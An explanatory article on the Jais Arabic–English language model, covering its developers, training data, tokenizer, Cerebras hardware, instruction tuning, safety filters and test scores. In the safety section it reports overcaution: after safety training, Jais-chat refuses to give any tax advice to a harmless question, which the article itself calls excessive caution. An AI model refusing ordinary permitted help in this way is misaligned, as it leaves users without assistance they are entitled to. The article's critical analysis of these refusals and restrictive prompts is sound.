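# Jais: the UAE's open Arabic–English language model of 2023

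## What Jais is, who built it and why

Jais is a large language model for Arabic and English. It writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Three organisations released it on 30 August 2023: Inception, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42; Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a graduate university in the same city; and Cerebras Systems, a Californian AI chip maker. The model is named after Jebel Jais, the highest mountain in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

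MBZUAI titled its 2023 launch statement *Meet “Jais”, The World’s Most Advanced Arabic Large Language Model*. *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper behind the release, makes a smaller claim, that the model had better knowledge and reasoning in Arabic than any other open model. The smaller claim is safer to rely on, since the paper also reports that the closed chatbots ChatGPT and Claude did better than Jais on mathematics, coding and several other kinds of task.

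### Two models and a licence

The release consisted of Jais, the base model, and Jais-chat, a version of it for conversation. Each has 13 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. That is far fewer than the 175 billion in GPT-3, the OpenAI model whose general design Jais follows.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. The three English words "and his house" are a single word in Arabic, which attaches the conjunction and the pronoun to the noun. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model works through billions of tokens and tries to predict each next one, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue a passage fluently but makes a poor assistant. Andrew Jackson, Inception's chief executive at the time, wrote on the Cerebras blog that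 a model at this stage may fail to follow complex instructions and tends to produce harmful or false text for certain inputs (Jackson, 2023, *Jais*). Instruction tuning, the further training that turned Jais into Jais-chat, addresses this with a large set of example requests and suitable answers.

The partners put both models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the work, including for profit. "Open weights" describes the release more exactly than the partners' term, "open source", because people could download, run and modify the trained parameters, but the paper only described the training data. Sahu and colleagues urged anyone who deployed the models to do their own safety testing first.

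MBZUAI credited a joint team from Inception and the university with training, fine-tuning and evaluating Jais. Inception also supplied some of the text, from its own crawl of Arabic news sites. G42's *Meet Jais, The World’s Most Advanced Arabic LLM* describes Inception as an applied AI research business dating from 2017. The team trained Jais on Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer that Cerebras had built with G42 and announced only weeks earlier. Cerebras seems to have contributed more than hardware, since seven of the paper's 31 authors worked there, including its chief executive, Andrew Feldman. Another 14 were at MBZUAI and ten at Inception.

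### The shortage of Arabic text

More than 400 million people speak Arabic, but the web has comparatively little Arabic text for a model to learn from. Computer Weekly cited figures from the data company Statista showing that 58.8% of web content was in English in January 2023 and 0.9% was in Arabic. Feldman told the magazine that other languages, including Spanish and Hindi, also have too little text online. Arabic has the further problem that much of its online text, he said, is poor translation from English, or religious writing and poetry, which are of limited use for building a chatbot.

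Written Arabic also differs from spoken Arabic. Arabic speakers write, broadcast and give speeches in Modern Standard Arabic, and use regional dialects for nearly everything else. The dialects differ in vocabulary as well as accent. An example conversation in *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a later generation of the model, gives the ways of asking a man how he is: *kayfa ḥāluka* in the standard language, *izzayak* in Egypt, *shlōnak* in the Gulf and *kīfak* in the Levant. People increasingly write in dialect too, sometimes in Latin letters, which is known as Arabizi. A model trained on newspapers and encyclopedias will handle the standard language far better than the dialects.

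Jackson told Computer Weekly that hardly anyone outside the media speaks formal Arabic, and that Inception was collecting conversational data so that a chatbot in Lebanon could answer in Lebanese Arabic. The first generation of Jais made little progress on this. The developers later wrote in *Jais 3* (2026) that the Arabic in the early models' training data was mainly the standard language, and in *Jais 2* they count Jais among the general-purpose Arabic models that "largely overlooked" dialects.

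Jackson gave three objections to putting a translation program in front of a good English model instead of building an Arabic one. Such a system can be no better than its translator, it lacks the knowledge of Arab life found mostly in Arabic texts, and it inherits the English model's licence terms. Inception soon disregarded the third objection. In 2024 it built part of its next family of models on Llama 2, from the American company Meta. OSAI Index's *Jais*, an entry in a catalogue that rates the openness of AI models, records that users had to accept a consent form before downloading the largest chat model of that line. The first two objections remain more persuasive, although they are arguments for training on Arabic text and do not on their own require building a model from scratch.

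### Arabic models before Jais

Arabic language models such as AraBERT, AraGPT2 and AraT5 had existed for some years. Sahu and colleagues acknowledged that such models did well once fine-tuned for a particular task, such as classifying the sentiment of a review. But they knew of no public Arabic model with more than a billion parameters that could handle a variety of tasks without specific training, an ability people expected of language models by 2023.

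The alternative was a multilingual model such as BLOOM, an open model from 2022 that covered 46 human languages, including Arabic. Jais's developers thought that other languages swamped the Arabic in the training data of multilingual models, and that the resulting models tended to do substantially worse than those dedicated to a single language. They therefore limited Jais to Arabic and English, with Arabic making up roughly a third of the training text.

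The nearest rival was JASMINE, a series of Arabic models with 350 million to 13 billion parameters. Its developers had published a paper but not released the models, and according to the paper the two largest were still in training. So another group had already planned an Arabic model of the same size as Jais, but the Jais team was the first to finish one and give it away.

Abu Dhabi already had its own open model, Falcon, from the government-backed Technology Innovation Institute. Sahu and colleagues grouped it with Meta's LLaMA as a model trained mostly on English, whose abilities did not carry over well to Arabic.

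### What the partners wanted from it

The most obvious motive was to make AI services work in Arabic. Sahu and colleagues listed chat assistants, customer service and the automation of office processes as likely commercial uses. They also hoped that researchers would build on the model. To encourage this, Inception and MBZUAI promised early access to current and future models to universities including Carnegie Mellon, Edinburgh and New York University Abu Dhabi. MBZUAI also presented the project as an example for other languages neglected in mainstream AI.

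The paper's conclusion gives a second motive: "empowering local players with sovereign and private deployment options". Sovereign AI is AI that a state can build, run and control itself. Private deployment, a more modest aim, means that an organisation runs the model on its own computers. Open weights allow a hospital or ministry to do this and to adjust the model with its own records. With a commercial chatbot, it would send its documents to another company's servers, usually abroad, and depend on that company to keep the service going. Computer Weekly presented independence from such companies as one of the main attractions of Jais for organisations in the Middle East.

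Jackson also described the choice as one between adopting models from outside and nurturing "indigenous AI capability", and the rise of Arabic models as a way to create sovereign capability in the UAE. By that measure Jais was a partial success. Emirati institutions led the work and owned the result, but the processors came from a company in California, and access to American chips would soon be central to G42's dealings with Washington. The term "sovereign" has since taken on a stricter meaning. When MBZUAI (2026) announced K2 Think V2, a reasoning model from the same three-way partnership, it used "fully sovereign" for a system open from end to end, starting with the pretraining data, a standard the 2023 Jais release would not meet.

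Prestige was another consideration. The launch statement spoke of "highlighting Abu Dhabi's leading position as a hub for AI", and the Jais paper described the model as a strategic step for government and business. Cerebras also had a new machine to sell. Most developers trained large models on clusters of graphics processors, chiefly from NVIDIA, and Cerebras needed to show that its wafer-sized chips could do the same work with less trouble. In the launch statement, Feldman called Jais "a testament to how incredibly easy CG-1 is to use", referring to the Condor Galaxy 1 computer. G42 had co-developed that computer, so it also stood to benefit from the publicity.

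### The first users

MBZUAI named seven organisations that would start using Jais and report back on it: the UAE's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and its Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology, the Department of Health – Abu Dhabi, the oil company ADNOC, Etihad Airways, First Abu Dhabi Bank, and the telecoms group e&. Computer Weekly reported that all but the bank had already begun. Neither account mentions any task they gave the model or any result. The list is therefore good evidence of which customers the partners had in mind, but weak evidence that the organisations used the model. All seven were Emirati, although most of the world's Arabic speakers live elsewhere. Computer Weekly also reported thousands of downloads from Hugging Face within a day of the release, which shows little more than curiosity among developers.

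### Later generations

Several later sets of models also carry the Jais name. The company behind them has changed its name too. G42 merged Inception with two sister businesses in October 2023 to form Core42 (The National, 2024), but continued to use the Inception name for its Arabic models. The 2026 releases come from "Inception42".

- **November 2023:** Jais 30B, with 30 billion parameters, from Core42 and the original partners. Inception42's *Jais-30b-chat-v1* describes its architecture as similar to that of the 13-billion-parameter model.
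- **August 2024:** a family of 20 models in eight sizes, from 590 million to 70 billion parameters, from Inception. Some started from scratch and others from Llama 2, according to Hugging Face's *Jais Family Model Card*.
- **December 2025:** Jais 2, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters, both from scratch. MBZUAI (2025) announced it jointly with Inception and Cerebras.
- **October 2026:** Jais 3, six models from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, from MBZUAI and Inception42, with Cerebras. Each began as the finished model of the same size in K2 Horizon, a fully open family that MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models had released in September.

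The byline of *Jais 3* includes Cerebras, although press reports of the launch, such as Arafa (2026), in *Talking your language*, and Emarat Al Youm's *«جيس 3».. منظومة ذكاء اصطناعي للكلام والكتابة والوكلاء بـ «العربية»* (2026), credit only the university and Inception42. According to the paper, the developers used Cerebras's CS-2 machines, the type on which the team had trained the original Jais, for the main Arabic training of the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models. They used NVIDIA processors for the other four, including the largest.

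## How Jais was trained: Arabic text, tokenizer and Cerebras machines

Jais's developers trained it on 395 billion tokens of text. They started with only 55 billion tokens of Arabic and expanded these to 116 billion through machine translation and repetition. The rest was English and program code. The table gives figures from Sahu and colleagues in billions of tokens.

| | Collected | After translation | After repetition | Share of training |
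|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55 | 72 | 116 | 29% |
| English | 232 | 232 | 232 | 59% |
| Code | 46 | 46 | 46 | 12% |
| Total | | | 395 | 100% |

### Finding and making Arabic text

Most of the Arabic came from web pages. The largest source, at 25 billion tokens, was the Arabic part of C4, a cleaned extract from the public web archive Common Crawl. The pages in C4 date from May 2019 or earlier. News collections supplied just over 2 billion tokens, tweets 0.2 billion, and all of Arabic Wikipedia 0.17 billion.

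The team then used Inception's own translation system to make more Arabic text from English. It took 3 billion tokens from English Wikipedia, about 17 times as much text as the Arabic edition had supplied, and 15 billion from a collection of English books called Books3. The 6,500 or so Arabic books in the dataset came to 1.8 billion tokens. The translation system scored 31 and 40 on two standard tests in BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. That is respectable but well short of a professional translator. Jackson's objection to relying on a translator therefore also applies to Jais, in a milder form, because a quarter of its Arabic text was machine-translated.

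Adding 18 billion translated tokens to the 55 billion collected gives 73 billion rather than 72 billion, a difference Sahu and colleagues attribute to rounding. But their list of collected text already includes the 3 billion tokens of translated Wikipedia, although it is captioned as excluding translations. Excluding its own translations, the team therefore had closer to 52 billion tokens of Arabic.

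The developers trained Jais on the Arabic text 1.6 times on average, and on the English and code once. Repeated text teaches a model less than new text would, but Jackson reported that Jais's Arabic kept improving after the first pass. For the later 30-billion-parameter model, according to Inception (2024), the developers repeated most of the Arabic four times while continuing to add new English and code.

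Jais was trained on a mix of one part Arabic to two parts English and 0.4 parts code. Arabic made up 29% of this mix, but the developers often gave its share as 33%, a figure that excludes code.

### Cleaning it

Some sources had already split their text into tokens, so the team first reversed this to make the format consistent. It then used rules to discard whole documents: very short or very long ones, those with too few Arabic characters or sentences, and any with a "word" of more than 100 characters, which is usually a long web address. The team stripped web-page code, rare diacritics and stock phrases, such as the name of a news channel, from the remaining documents. It also used a small language model to help find garbled passages. Finally, it removed near-duplicates with a technique that gives similar documents matching short codes, which avoids comparing every possible pair.

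After deduplication, the English data was about a fifth of its original size, but English text is plentiful enough that this did not matter. The team filtered Arabic less aggressively because Arabic text was scarce, and it tested many of the filtering rules on small models first. It is unclear how much Arabic remained, since Jackson gives the same one-fifth figure for the data as a whole.

Even these gentler rules were probably too strict. *Jais 2* reports that the original process could reject a document for a small amount of noise. The developers later dropped only documents that were mostly noise and cleaned the rest sentence by sentence.

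### The Beijing collection

About 40% of the collected Arabic, or 22.3 billion tokens, came through ArabicText 2022, a dataset from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). BAAI (2022) described it as more than 200 gigabytes of publicly available web text, produced with Inception's research institute in Abu Dhabi and two Egyptian institutions, the Bibliotheca Alexandrina and the Arab Academy for Science, Technology and Maritime Transport.

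Much of the collection was web crawl data that others had gathered. Two of its parts, OSCAR and CC100, are extracts from Common Crawl, and another, ArabicWeb16, is an older research crawl. BAAI's *ArabicText 2022,数据量最大的开源阿拉伯语预训练数据集ArabicText2022* lists one part as collected by the academy itself. That part supplied 8.2 billion tokens, or 15% of the Arabic that the Jais team collected. The academy's main contribution was to assemble and clean pages from the Arabic web. The pages were not Chinese in origin, but the academy's cleaning choices will have affected the text Jais was trained on.

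The dataset's licence is a more practical difficulty. BAAI limited the data to academic research and left users responsible for any copyright in the pages, but the Jais partners released their model for commercial use. Inception helped make the dataset, so it may have had wider rights to it than an ordinary user.

### The pirated books

Books3 has a worse legal problem. Van der Sar explains in *Ex-Meta Researcher Torrented Pirated Books Dataset* that it contains nearly 200,000 books from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Jais's developers used 25 billion tokens of it in English, as part of a public collection called The Pile, and also translated 15 billion tokens into Arabic. If they repeated the translated books as often as the rest of the Arabic, Books3 accounted for about 49 billion of Jais's 395 billion training tokens, or about an eighth. Translating the books does not remove the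 problem, because copyright generally covers translations too.

Many AI developers used The Pile in 2023, and the Jais team named Books3 in its paper, but attitudes were already changing. The Danish group Rights Alliance had Books3 taken offline in mid-August, about two weeks before Jais was released. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* lists Books3 among the sources of that library. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, but according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026), the settlement covers books from two other pirate libraries.

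These cases suggest that Jais's developers are more legally vulnerable for how they obtained the books than for what they did with them. No court has settled the question for models in general, and it is unclear how far American law would apply to an Abu Dhabi company, even one that trained its model on a computer in California.

### Why most of the text is English

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that, for a given amount of computation, a model does best with roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. 72 billion Arabic tokens would suit a model of 3.6 billion parameters by that rule. Sahu and colleagues apply the same rule and get 6 to 7 billion parameters, but they don't show the calculation.

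The Jais team suggests that Arabic might need as few as 14 tokens per parameter, partly because an Arabic word can include a conjunction and a pronoun. At that ratio, the Arabic data would support a model with 5.1 billion parameters, still below the published estimate. Counting repeated Arabic text as if it were new gives 116 billion tokens, enough for 5.8 billion parameters at 20 tokens each or 8.3 billion at 14. The published estimate therefore makes sense if repeated text is nearly as useful as new text. Otherwise, Arabic would have to need only 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, fewer than the team's experiments indicated. Even with repeated text counted in full, there was too little Arabic for an Arabic-only model with 13 billion parameters, which would need 260 billion tokens at 20 per parameter or 182 billion at 14.

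The developers could build a smaller model, or they could make up for the shortage of Arabic text with English and hope that what the model learned from English would carry over. To test the second option, they trained models of six sizes, from 590 million to 30 billion parameters, each for one pass through its data. They kept the amount of Arabic the same, varied the amount of English, and measured how well each model predicted Arabic text it had not seen (its validation loss).

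Adding English made predictions worse in the models with 590 million and 1.3 billion parameters, but better in those with 6.7 billion and 13 billion. This is probably because a small model has too little capacity for both languages, while a larger one can learn both and reuse what they share, such as facts and patterns of argument. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on one part Arabic to two parts English beat an Arabic-only model with 30 billion parameters by a wide margin.

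The larger model was a weak comparison, since it had only 2.4 tokens of text per parameter. But the two runs would have needed similar amounts of computation. One pass through 72 billion Arabic and 144 billion English tokens with the smaller model takes about 30% more than one pass through the Arabic alone with the larger. So the experiment is decent evidence that a developer short of Arabic text should use its available computation for English text before using it for more parameters. It is weaker evidence on the best ratio, because the team did not try every mix at every size. Sahu and colleagues also cite experiments by another group in which ten times as much English degraded a model's performance.

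Validation loss measures prediction, not usefulness. Jackson reported, however, that the bilingual model also beat Arabic-only ones on Arabic language tasks.

### The tokenizer

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a model processes it. The Jais team built its own tokenizer with byte-pair encoding. This method starts from the smallest units of text, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token. After thousands of repetitions, common words are single tokens and rare words are still split into several.

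A tokenizer's vocabulary depends heavily on the sample of text used to build it. OpenAI's GPT-2 tokenizer, which many models had adopted, was developed mainly on English, and it breaks even a common Arabic word such as *limādhā* ("why") into single letters. The Jais team used a sample of 10 billion words, half English and half Arabic, to build a vocabulary of 84,992 entries. It then compared tokenizers by fertility, the average number of tokens per word.

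| Tokenizer | Arabic | English | Code | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | 1.050 | 1.010 | 1.006 | 84,992 |
| BERT Arabic | 1.125 | 1.632 | 1.313 | 32,000 |
| BLOOM | 1.195 | 1.083 | 1.000 | 250,000 |
| GPT-2 | 4.171 | 1.095 | 1.294 | 50,257 |

Jais trained on passages of 2,048 tokens. At 1.050 tokens per Arabic word, a passage holds about 1,950 words, compared with about 490 using GPT-2's tokenizer. Reading or writing a given Arabic text also takes about a quarter as many steps as it would with GPT-2's tokenizer. BLOOM's tokenizer is fairly close to Jais's in efficiency, but its vocabulary is three times as large. Each vocabulary entry needs its own row of parameters, so a vocabulary of that size would take up 1.3 billion parameters in a model as wide as Jais, instead of 0.4 billion.

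Fertility figures this close to 1 probably make the tokenizer look slightly better than it is, because the team measured them on its own validation text. Dialect spellings and Arabizi would presumably split into more tokens.

### The design of the network

Jais is a transformer, the standard type of network for language models. It has 40 layers. In each layer, an attention step lets each token draw information from earlier ones, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. The network represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers.

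Attention needs a way to account for word order. Jais uses ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. Nearby words count for more unless a distant one is especially relevant. ALiBi gave Jais only a small benefit on texts longer than those used in training, although in theory it lets a model handle them, and the developers advertised this as a strength. Inception later found that accuracy declined beyond about 1.25 times the training length, or about 2,560 tokens. When testers hid a fact in a long irrelevant text, Jais-chat's ability to find it fell sharply after 2,048 tokens.

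The feed-forward step uses a function called SwiGLU, which computes two versions of its input and multiplies them together, so that one controls how much of the other passes through. This tends to improve results but needs three grids of parameters instead of the older design's two. The team made each grid a third narrower to keep the total number of parameters the same.

Testing many values for settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step changes the parameters, would take too much computing power on a 13-billion-parameter model. The Jais team used maximal update parametrization, a way of scaling a network's starting values and learning rates so that the best settings for a narrow network also suit a wide one. It tuned these settings on a model with about 40 million parameters, then transferred them to the full model, which is more than 300 times as large.

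### Sixteen Cerebras machines

Training requires storing four numbers for each parameter: its value, the latest correction to it and two running averages. At the usual four bytes per number, 13 billion parameters take up about 208 gigabytes. The leading graphics processors of 2023 had 80 gigabytes of memory each, so engineers had to divide a model of this size among several processors and coordinate the parts, which is laborious to set up.

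Condor Galaxy 1 avoids splitting the model across machines by keeping its parameters in a separate store called MemoryX. The calculations for Jais ran on 16 machines called CS-2s, each built around one processor the size of a whole silicon wafer. At each training step, a network called SwarmX copies the first layer's parameters from MemoryX to all 16 machines, and each machine applies them to its own share of the text. The process repeats for each remaining layer. The machines then work backwards through the layers to calculate corrections, SwarmX adds these up, and MemoryX updates the parameters. Cerebras calls this method weight streaming.

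Sahu and colleagues say that training ran for 100,551 steps, each using 3,392 passages of 2,048 tokens. That would make 699 billion tokens, far more than the 395 billion used to train Jais. The model's Hugging Face page, Inception42's *Jais-13b*, gives the same number of steps but only 1,920 passages per step, which comes to 395 billion tokens. The paper's figure of 3,392 is almost certainly a mistake. With 1,920 passages per step, each machine handled 120.

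Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common estimate: two for the prediction and four for the corrections. For Jais, that is 6 × 13 billion parameters × 395 billion tokens, or about 3 × 10²² operations. Training ran from 23 June to 18 July 2023 according to the paper, and took about 22 days according to Jackson. Over 22 days, the 16 machines together would have performed about 16 quadrillion useful operations a second, or about one quadrillion each.

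That is less than 2% of the speed Cerebras advertised. The company claimed 4 exaflops (4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) for the full 64-machine computer, but this assumed "sparse" calculations, in which the hardware skips multiplications by zero. Jackson wrote that the setup trained the model significantly faster than clusters of graphics processors would, but gave no measurement. An A100, NVIDIA's main training chip of the preceding years, could sustain perhaps 150 trillion operations a second, so each CS-2 did the work of about seven A100s. The machines' simplicity was a stronger argument for using them.

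### What Jais 2 changed

The developers had far more text for Jais 2, including 624 billion tokens of Arabic. They reprocessed the earlier Arabic corpus with the looser filters and added poetry, literature, religious works and scientific writing. They also collected text in 17 dialects, although this came to only about 600 million tokens, or 0.1% of the Arabic.

The team kept the bilingual approach. When it tested different mixes again, one part Arabic to two parts English still gave a good balance. It settled on somewhat more Arabic, 28% of the total against 40% general web text, to use all the Arabic it had. It also compared three large English web collections and chose the one that helped Arabic most, although another gave the best overall English results at most of the sizes tested.

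The tokenizer grew to 150,272 entries. The sample used to build it was 31% Arabic, 21% English and 21% French, with smaller amounts of other languages to make later expansion easier. The developers replaced ALiBi with rotary position encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating the numbers that attention compares. In their tests, it performed better than ALiBi at the training length and at longer lengths. They trained on passages of 8,192 tokens, four times as long as before, and used up to 64 CS-2 machines.

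There is more Arabic text now, but still not enough. Arabic web text and literature made up only about 19% of the mix for the Arabic training of *Jais 3*, while translated and synthetic Arabic made up twice as much.

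## Jais-chat: instruction tuning, safety measures and test results

The team created Jais-chat by training Jais further on 9.7 million pairs of requests and answers, 6.0 million in English and 3.7 million in Arabic.

### The tuning data

About two thirds of the English pairs came from P3 and Super-NaturalInstructions. These are collections of older language-processing exercises, such as classifying a text or extracting information from it, rewritten as instructions. Their answers average about ten words. Baize, the largest set of dialogues, supplied another 600,000 pairs. Researchers had used ChatGPT to generate several of the smaller sets, which came to about 380,000 pairs. The Jais team added 19 pairs of its own about the model's developer.

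Few instruction-tuning datasets existed in Arabic, so the team translated much of the English material with Inception's translation system. It left out tasks that translation could spoil, such as counting words. According to Sahu and colleagues' figures, these translations made up 60% of the Arabic pairs but only 30% of the words in the Arabic answers, because most translated answers were short. Most of the other answer text came from the Arabic part of xP3, a multilingual collection similar to P3. The developers also used Wikipedia and other sources to create about 29,000 pairs on the UAE and its region, or 0.3% of the total, with roughly half in each language.

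The 30% figure is the better guide to how much translated Arabic Jais-chat learned to write, because the model read each request but training corrected only its predictions of the answer. Requests made up about 81% of the words in the data, so if training had covered them too, most of the corrections would have taught the model to write requests.

According to *Jais-13b-chat*, Inception42's Hugging Face page for the model, tuning took 8,705 steps of 3,392 pairs each, or about three passes through the data. The paper's mistaken figure for pretraining probably came from these tuning figures.

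Sahu and colleagues describe no training on human preferences, the further stage in which a model learns to favour the answers that people rank higher. One of their sources, HH-RLHF, was suitable for this because it pairs each request with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used only the preferred answers, so Jais-chat learned from good examples without bad ones for contrast. The developers added preference training in *Jais 2*.

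### Four safety measures

The partners put one safety measure into the model itself and three around it, on their public chat site.

| Measure | What it does | Comes with the downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples | Train the model to decline harmful requests | Yes |
| System prompt | Gives the model rules before each conversation | No, but the model's page prints a version to copy |
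| Classifiers | Block hateful or offensive messages | No |
| Keyword filter | Blocks messages containing listed words | No |

The refusal examples number about 44,600, or 0.46% of the tuning pairs. Many came from Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful output. The team also translated these questions into Arabic. Other examples drew on OLID, a dataset of offensive language, and about 1,000 Arabic items on religion and politics from the web. The developers wanted Jais-chat to refuse to help with crime, protect private information, take care with medical and legal questions, and remind users who relied on it too heavily that it was a chatbot.

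Sahu and colleagues print five examples of answers from before and after the safety training as evidence that it worked. Asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the earlier model suggested buying a gun and spending the last dollar on ice cream, and the later one declined. Another user asked how their mother had always avoided paying taxes. The earlier model suggested claiming a dependant, which can be legal, while the later one refused to give any tax advice. That refusal looks like excessive caution as much as safety. All five examples are in English, although the model was built mainly for Arabic. The paper gives no refusal rates for harmful or harmless requests, so the examples show that the training could change an answer but not how often it did.

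The chat site placed a system prompt, a passage of instructions in Arabic or English, before each conversation. The instructions for Jais-chat were to be helpful and honest, to avoid illegal or offensive content, and to give no medical, legal or financial advice. They also included "Refuse to write verses from the Quran" and "do not say bad things about anything". The English version on the model's page includes the second of these but not the first. The prompt is about 300 words long and takes up roughly a sixth of the 2,048 tokens that Jais could handle well.

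The classifiers were two small models, one for hate speech and one for offensive language, built on an Arabic language model called JABER. The team trained them on 7,000 labelled examples and checked them on 1,000 more. If either classifier flagged a message, the site returned a refusal without passing the message to Jais-chat.

The hate speech classifier was 96.6% accurate, but its F1 score was only 81.02%. Accuracy counts all correct decisions, including the easy ones about harmless messages. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful messages that the classifier flags. It equals the number of hateful messages it correctly flags divided by the sum of that number and half the number of mistakes.

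An accuracy of 96.6% means 34 mistakes in 1,000 messages. The published F1 is consistent with this only if it is the average of two scores, 98% for recognising harmless messages and 64% for recognising hateful ones. The classifier would then have caught 30 hateful messages, since 30 ÷ (30 + 17) is 64%, where 17 is half the number of mistakes. The sample held between 30 and 64 hateful messages, depending on how many of the mistakes were hateful messages it missed, so a filter that let everything through would have been about 94% to 97% accurate. For offensive language, the same calculation from the published 94.8% accuracy and 91.04% F1 gives a better result, with 150 correct detections, 52 mistakes and a score of 85% for recognising offensive messages.

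The keyword filter used a public list of obscene words that the team expanded. Sahu and colleagues call it effective but give no measurements, and they acknowledge that it could block innocent messages. The filter and the classifiers checked users' messages, not Jais-chat's replies, so a politely worded request for something dangerous could pass both.

An organisation that ran Jais-chat on its own computers, as the partners had encouraged, got only the refusal examples unless it rebuilt the rest.

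### Religion and politics

There is a good case for the Quran rule. Muslims regard the Arabic text as the word of God, and a language model can easily produce a sentence that sounds like a verse but is not one. Refusing avoids that mistake but also turns away a student who wants a genuine verse.

The instruction to say nothing bad about anything is harder to justify as cultural sensitivity. Taken literally, it rules out criticism of a government or a war as well as insults. The refusal examples also covered "certain aspects of religion and politics", which Sahu and colleagues do not list. Jais's developers worked in a country whose laws restrict criticism of the government, so one can read these limits as political. But the 2023 prompt does not give any government special protection, and companies elsewhere also train chatbots to avoid political arguments.

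*Jais 2* contains stronger evidence of political restriction. The Arabic system prompt for that generation requires complete neutrality on political and cultural subjects, and short, general answers without details or any mention of parties or points of view. The English version has no such instruction. If the prompt works as written, a user who asks about politics in Arabic will learn less than one who asks in English. The developers' guidelines for writing training examples are more balanced. Under them, answers about social inequality should refer to government programmes where relevant, but also recognise marginalised groups' views if data support them.

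### The 2023 test scores

Sahu and colleagues compared Jais with other open models on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, common sense, and misinformation and bias. The table shows average scores as percentages. BLOOMz and mT0 are multilingual models that other researchers had tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| LLaMA2-chat, 13 billion parameters | 38.1 | 57.7 |
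| mT0-xxl, 13 billion | 40.9 | 50.1 |
| BLOOMz, 7.1 billion | 42.9 | 57.6 |
| Jais-chat, 6.7 billion | 46.4 | 54.3 |
| Jais, 13 billion | 46.5 | 53.9 |
| Jais-chat, 13 billion | 48.4 | 57.3 |

Jais-chat had the best Arabic average, 5.5 points ahead of BLOOMz. Some of that lead came from its size, since a 6.7-billion-parameter version led by only 3.5 points. In English, Jais-chat nearly matched LLaMA2-chat, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, compared with Jais's 232 billion English tokens. BLOOMz scored slightly higher than Jais-chat in English with about half as many parameters, a result that the paper's discussion of the results does not mention.

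More than a third of Jais-chat's lead over BLOOMz in Arabic came from one test, HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. Jais-chat scored 61.4% and BLOOMz 38.1%. Without that test, the lead would have been just under 4 points. On misinformation and bias, BLOOMz scored 52.1% and Jais-chat 50.6%, both close to the 47.3% expected from guessing, although Sahu and colleagues state that Jais was superior on all criteria.

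The team had translated most of the Arabic tests from English with Inception's own translation system. Translated tests are cheap to make, and every model gets the same questions, so a gap as large as the one on HellaSwag probably reflects a real difference in handling Arabic sentences. They are much weaker evidence of how much a model knows about the Arab world, because the questions keep their original, often American, setting. A test of American stereotypes can miss prejudices that matter more in Arabic. Translation errors can also change which answer is correct. Jais also had an advantage because it had trained on Arabic text produced by the same translation system.

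Three tests did not use machine translation. Native speakers translated MMLU, a large set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the other two tests were originally in Arabic. Jais-chat beat BLOOMz by 39.7% to 34.9% on EXAMS, a set of about 500 school questions, and by 52.6% to 44.0% on 175 university questions about Arabic literature. Those leads, about 24 and 15 questions, support the ranking but are too small to establish how far ahead Jais-chat was.

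In these tests, the testing program joined each possible answer to the question and chose the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the models did not have to write anything. The results can be a poor guide to how well a model converses. BLOOMz was the strongest rival on multiple choice, but averaged less than 1 out of 10 against Jais-chat when both had to write answers in Arabic.

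### GPT-4 as judge

For that second comparison, the team had translators put 80 open-ended questions into Arabic. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was shown two answers at a time in random order and scored each from 0 to 10. The team compared each of the six best models with the other five on every question, giving each model 400 scores and a maximum of 4,000 points.

Jais-chat scored about 400 points below both ChatGPT and Claude, or one point per answer. On common sense, knowledge, writing and general questions, which made up half the total, it was only 35 points behind Claude and 114 behind ChatGPT. Most of the gap came from estimation problems, hypothetical questions, role play and, above all, mathematics and coding.

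This comparison is better evidence of how Jais-chat performed as an assistant than the multiple-choice tests are. But the judge came from the same company as one of the models it scored, and may have favoured that model's style. Such a bias could also have helped Jais-chat, since some of its tuning data came from ChatGPT. The team did not use human judges to check the scores.

### Later tests by others

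Arabic tests for language models have since improved. ArabicMMLU, published in 2024, avoids the problems of translation by using questions from school exams in North Africa, the Levant and the Gulf. Five of its 13 authors had also worked on Jais.

*HELM Arabic*, a Stanford University ranking (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025), used ArabicMMLU and six other tests. Two of the six also came from MBZUAI, including the human translation of MMLU made for Jais. Models built or tuned specifically for Arabic, including the Jais family, did worse than general multilingual models. The best open model was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which averaged 0.786 out of 1.

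Mai and colleagues suggest that age may explain the result, because the newest of the Arabic models dated from October 2024. They did not include Jais 2, which came out the same month as the ranking. They worked with Arabic.AI, a company whose own model came first, but they published every answer so that others could check the scores. A later correction for a software error changed some scores slightly. The ranking shows that by late 2025 a developer choosing an open model for Arabic had good reason to look beyond the older Arabic ones, though not that specialising in Arabic is useless.

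### Jais 2 and Jais 3

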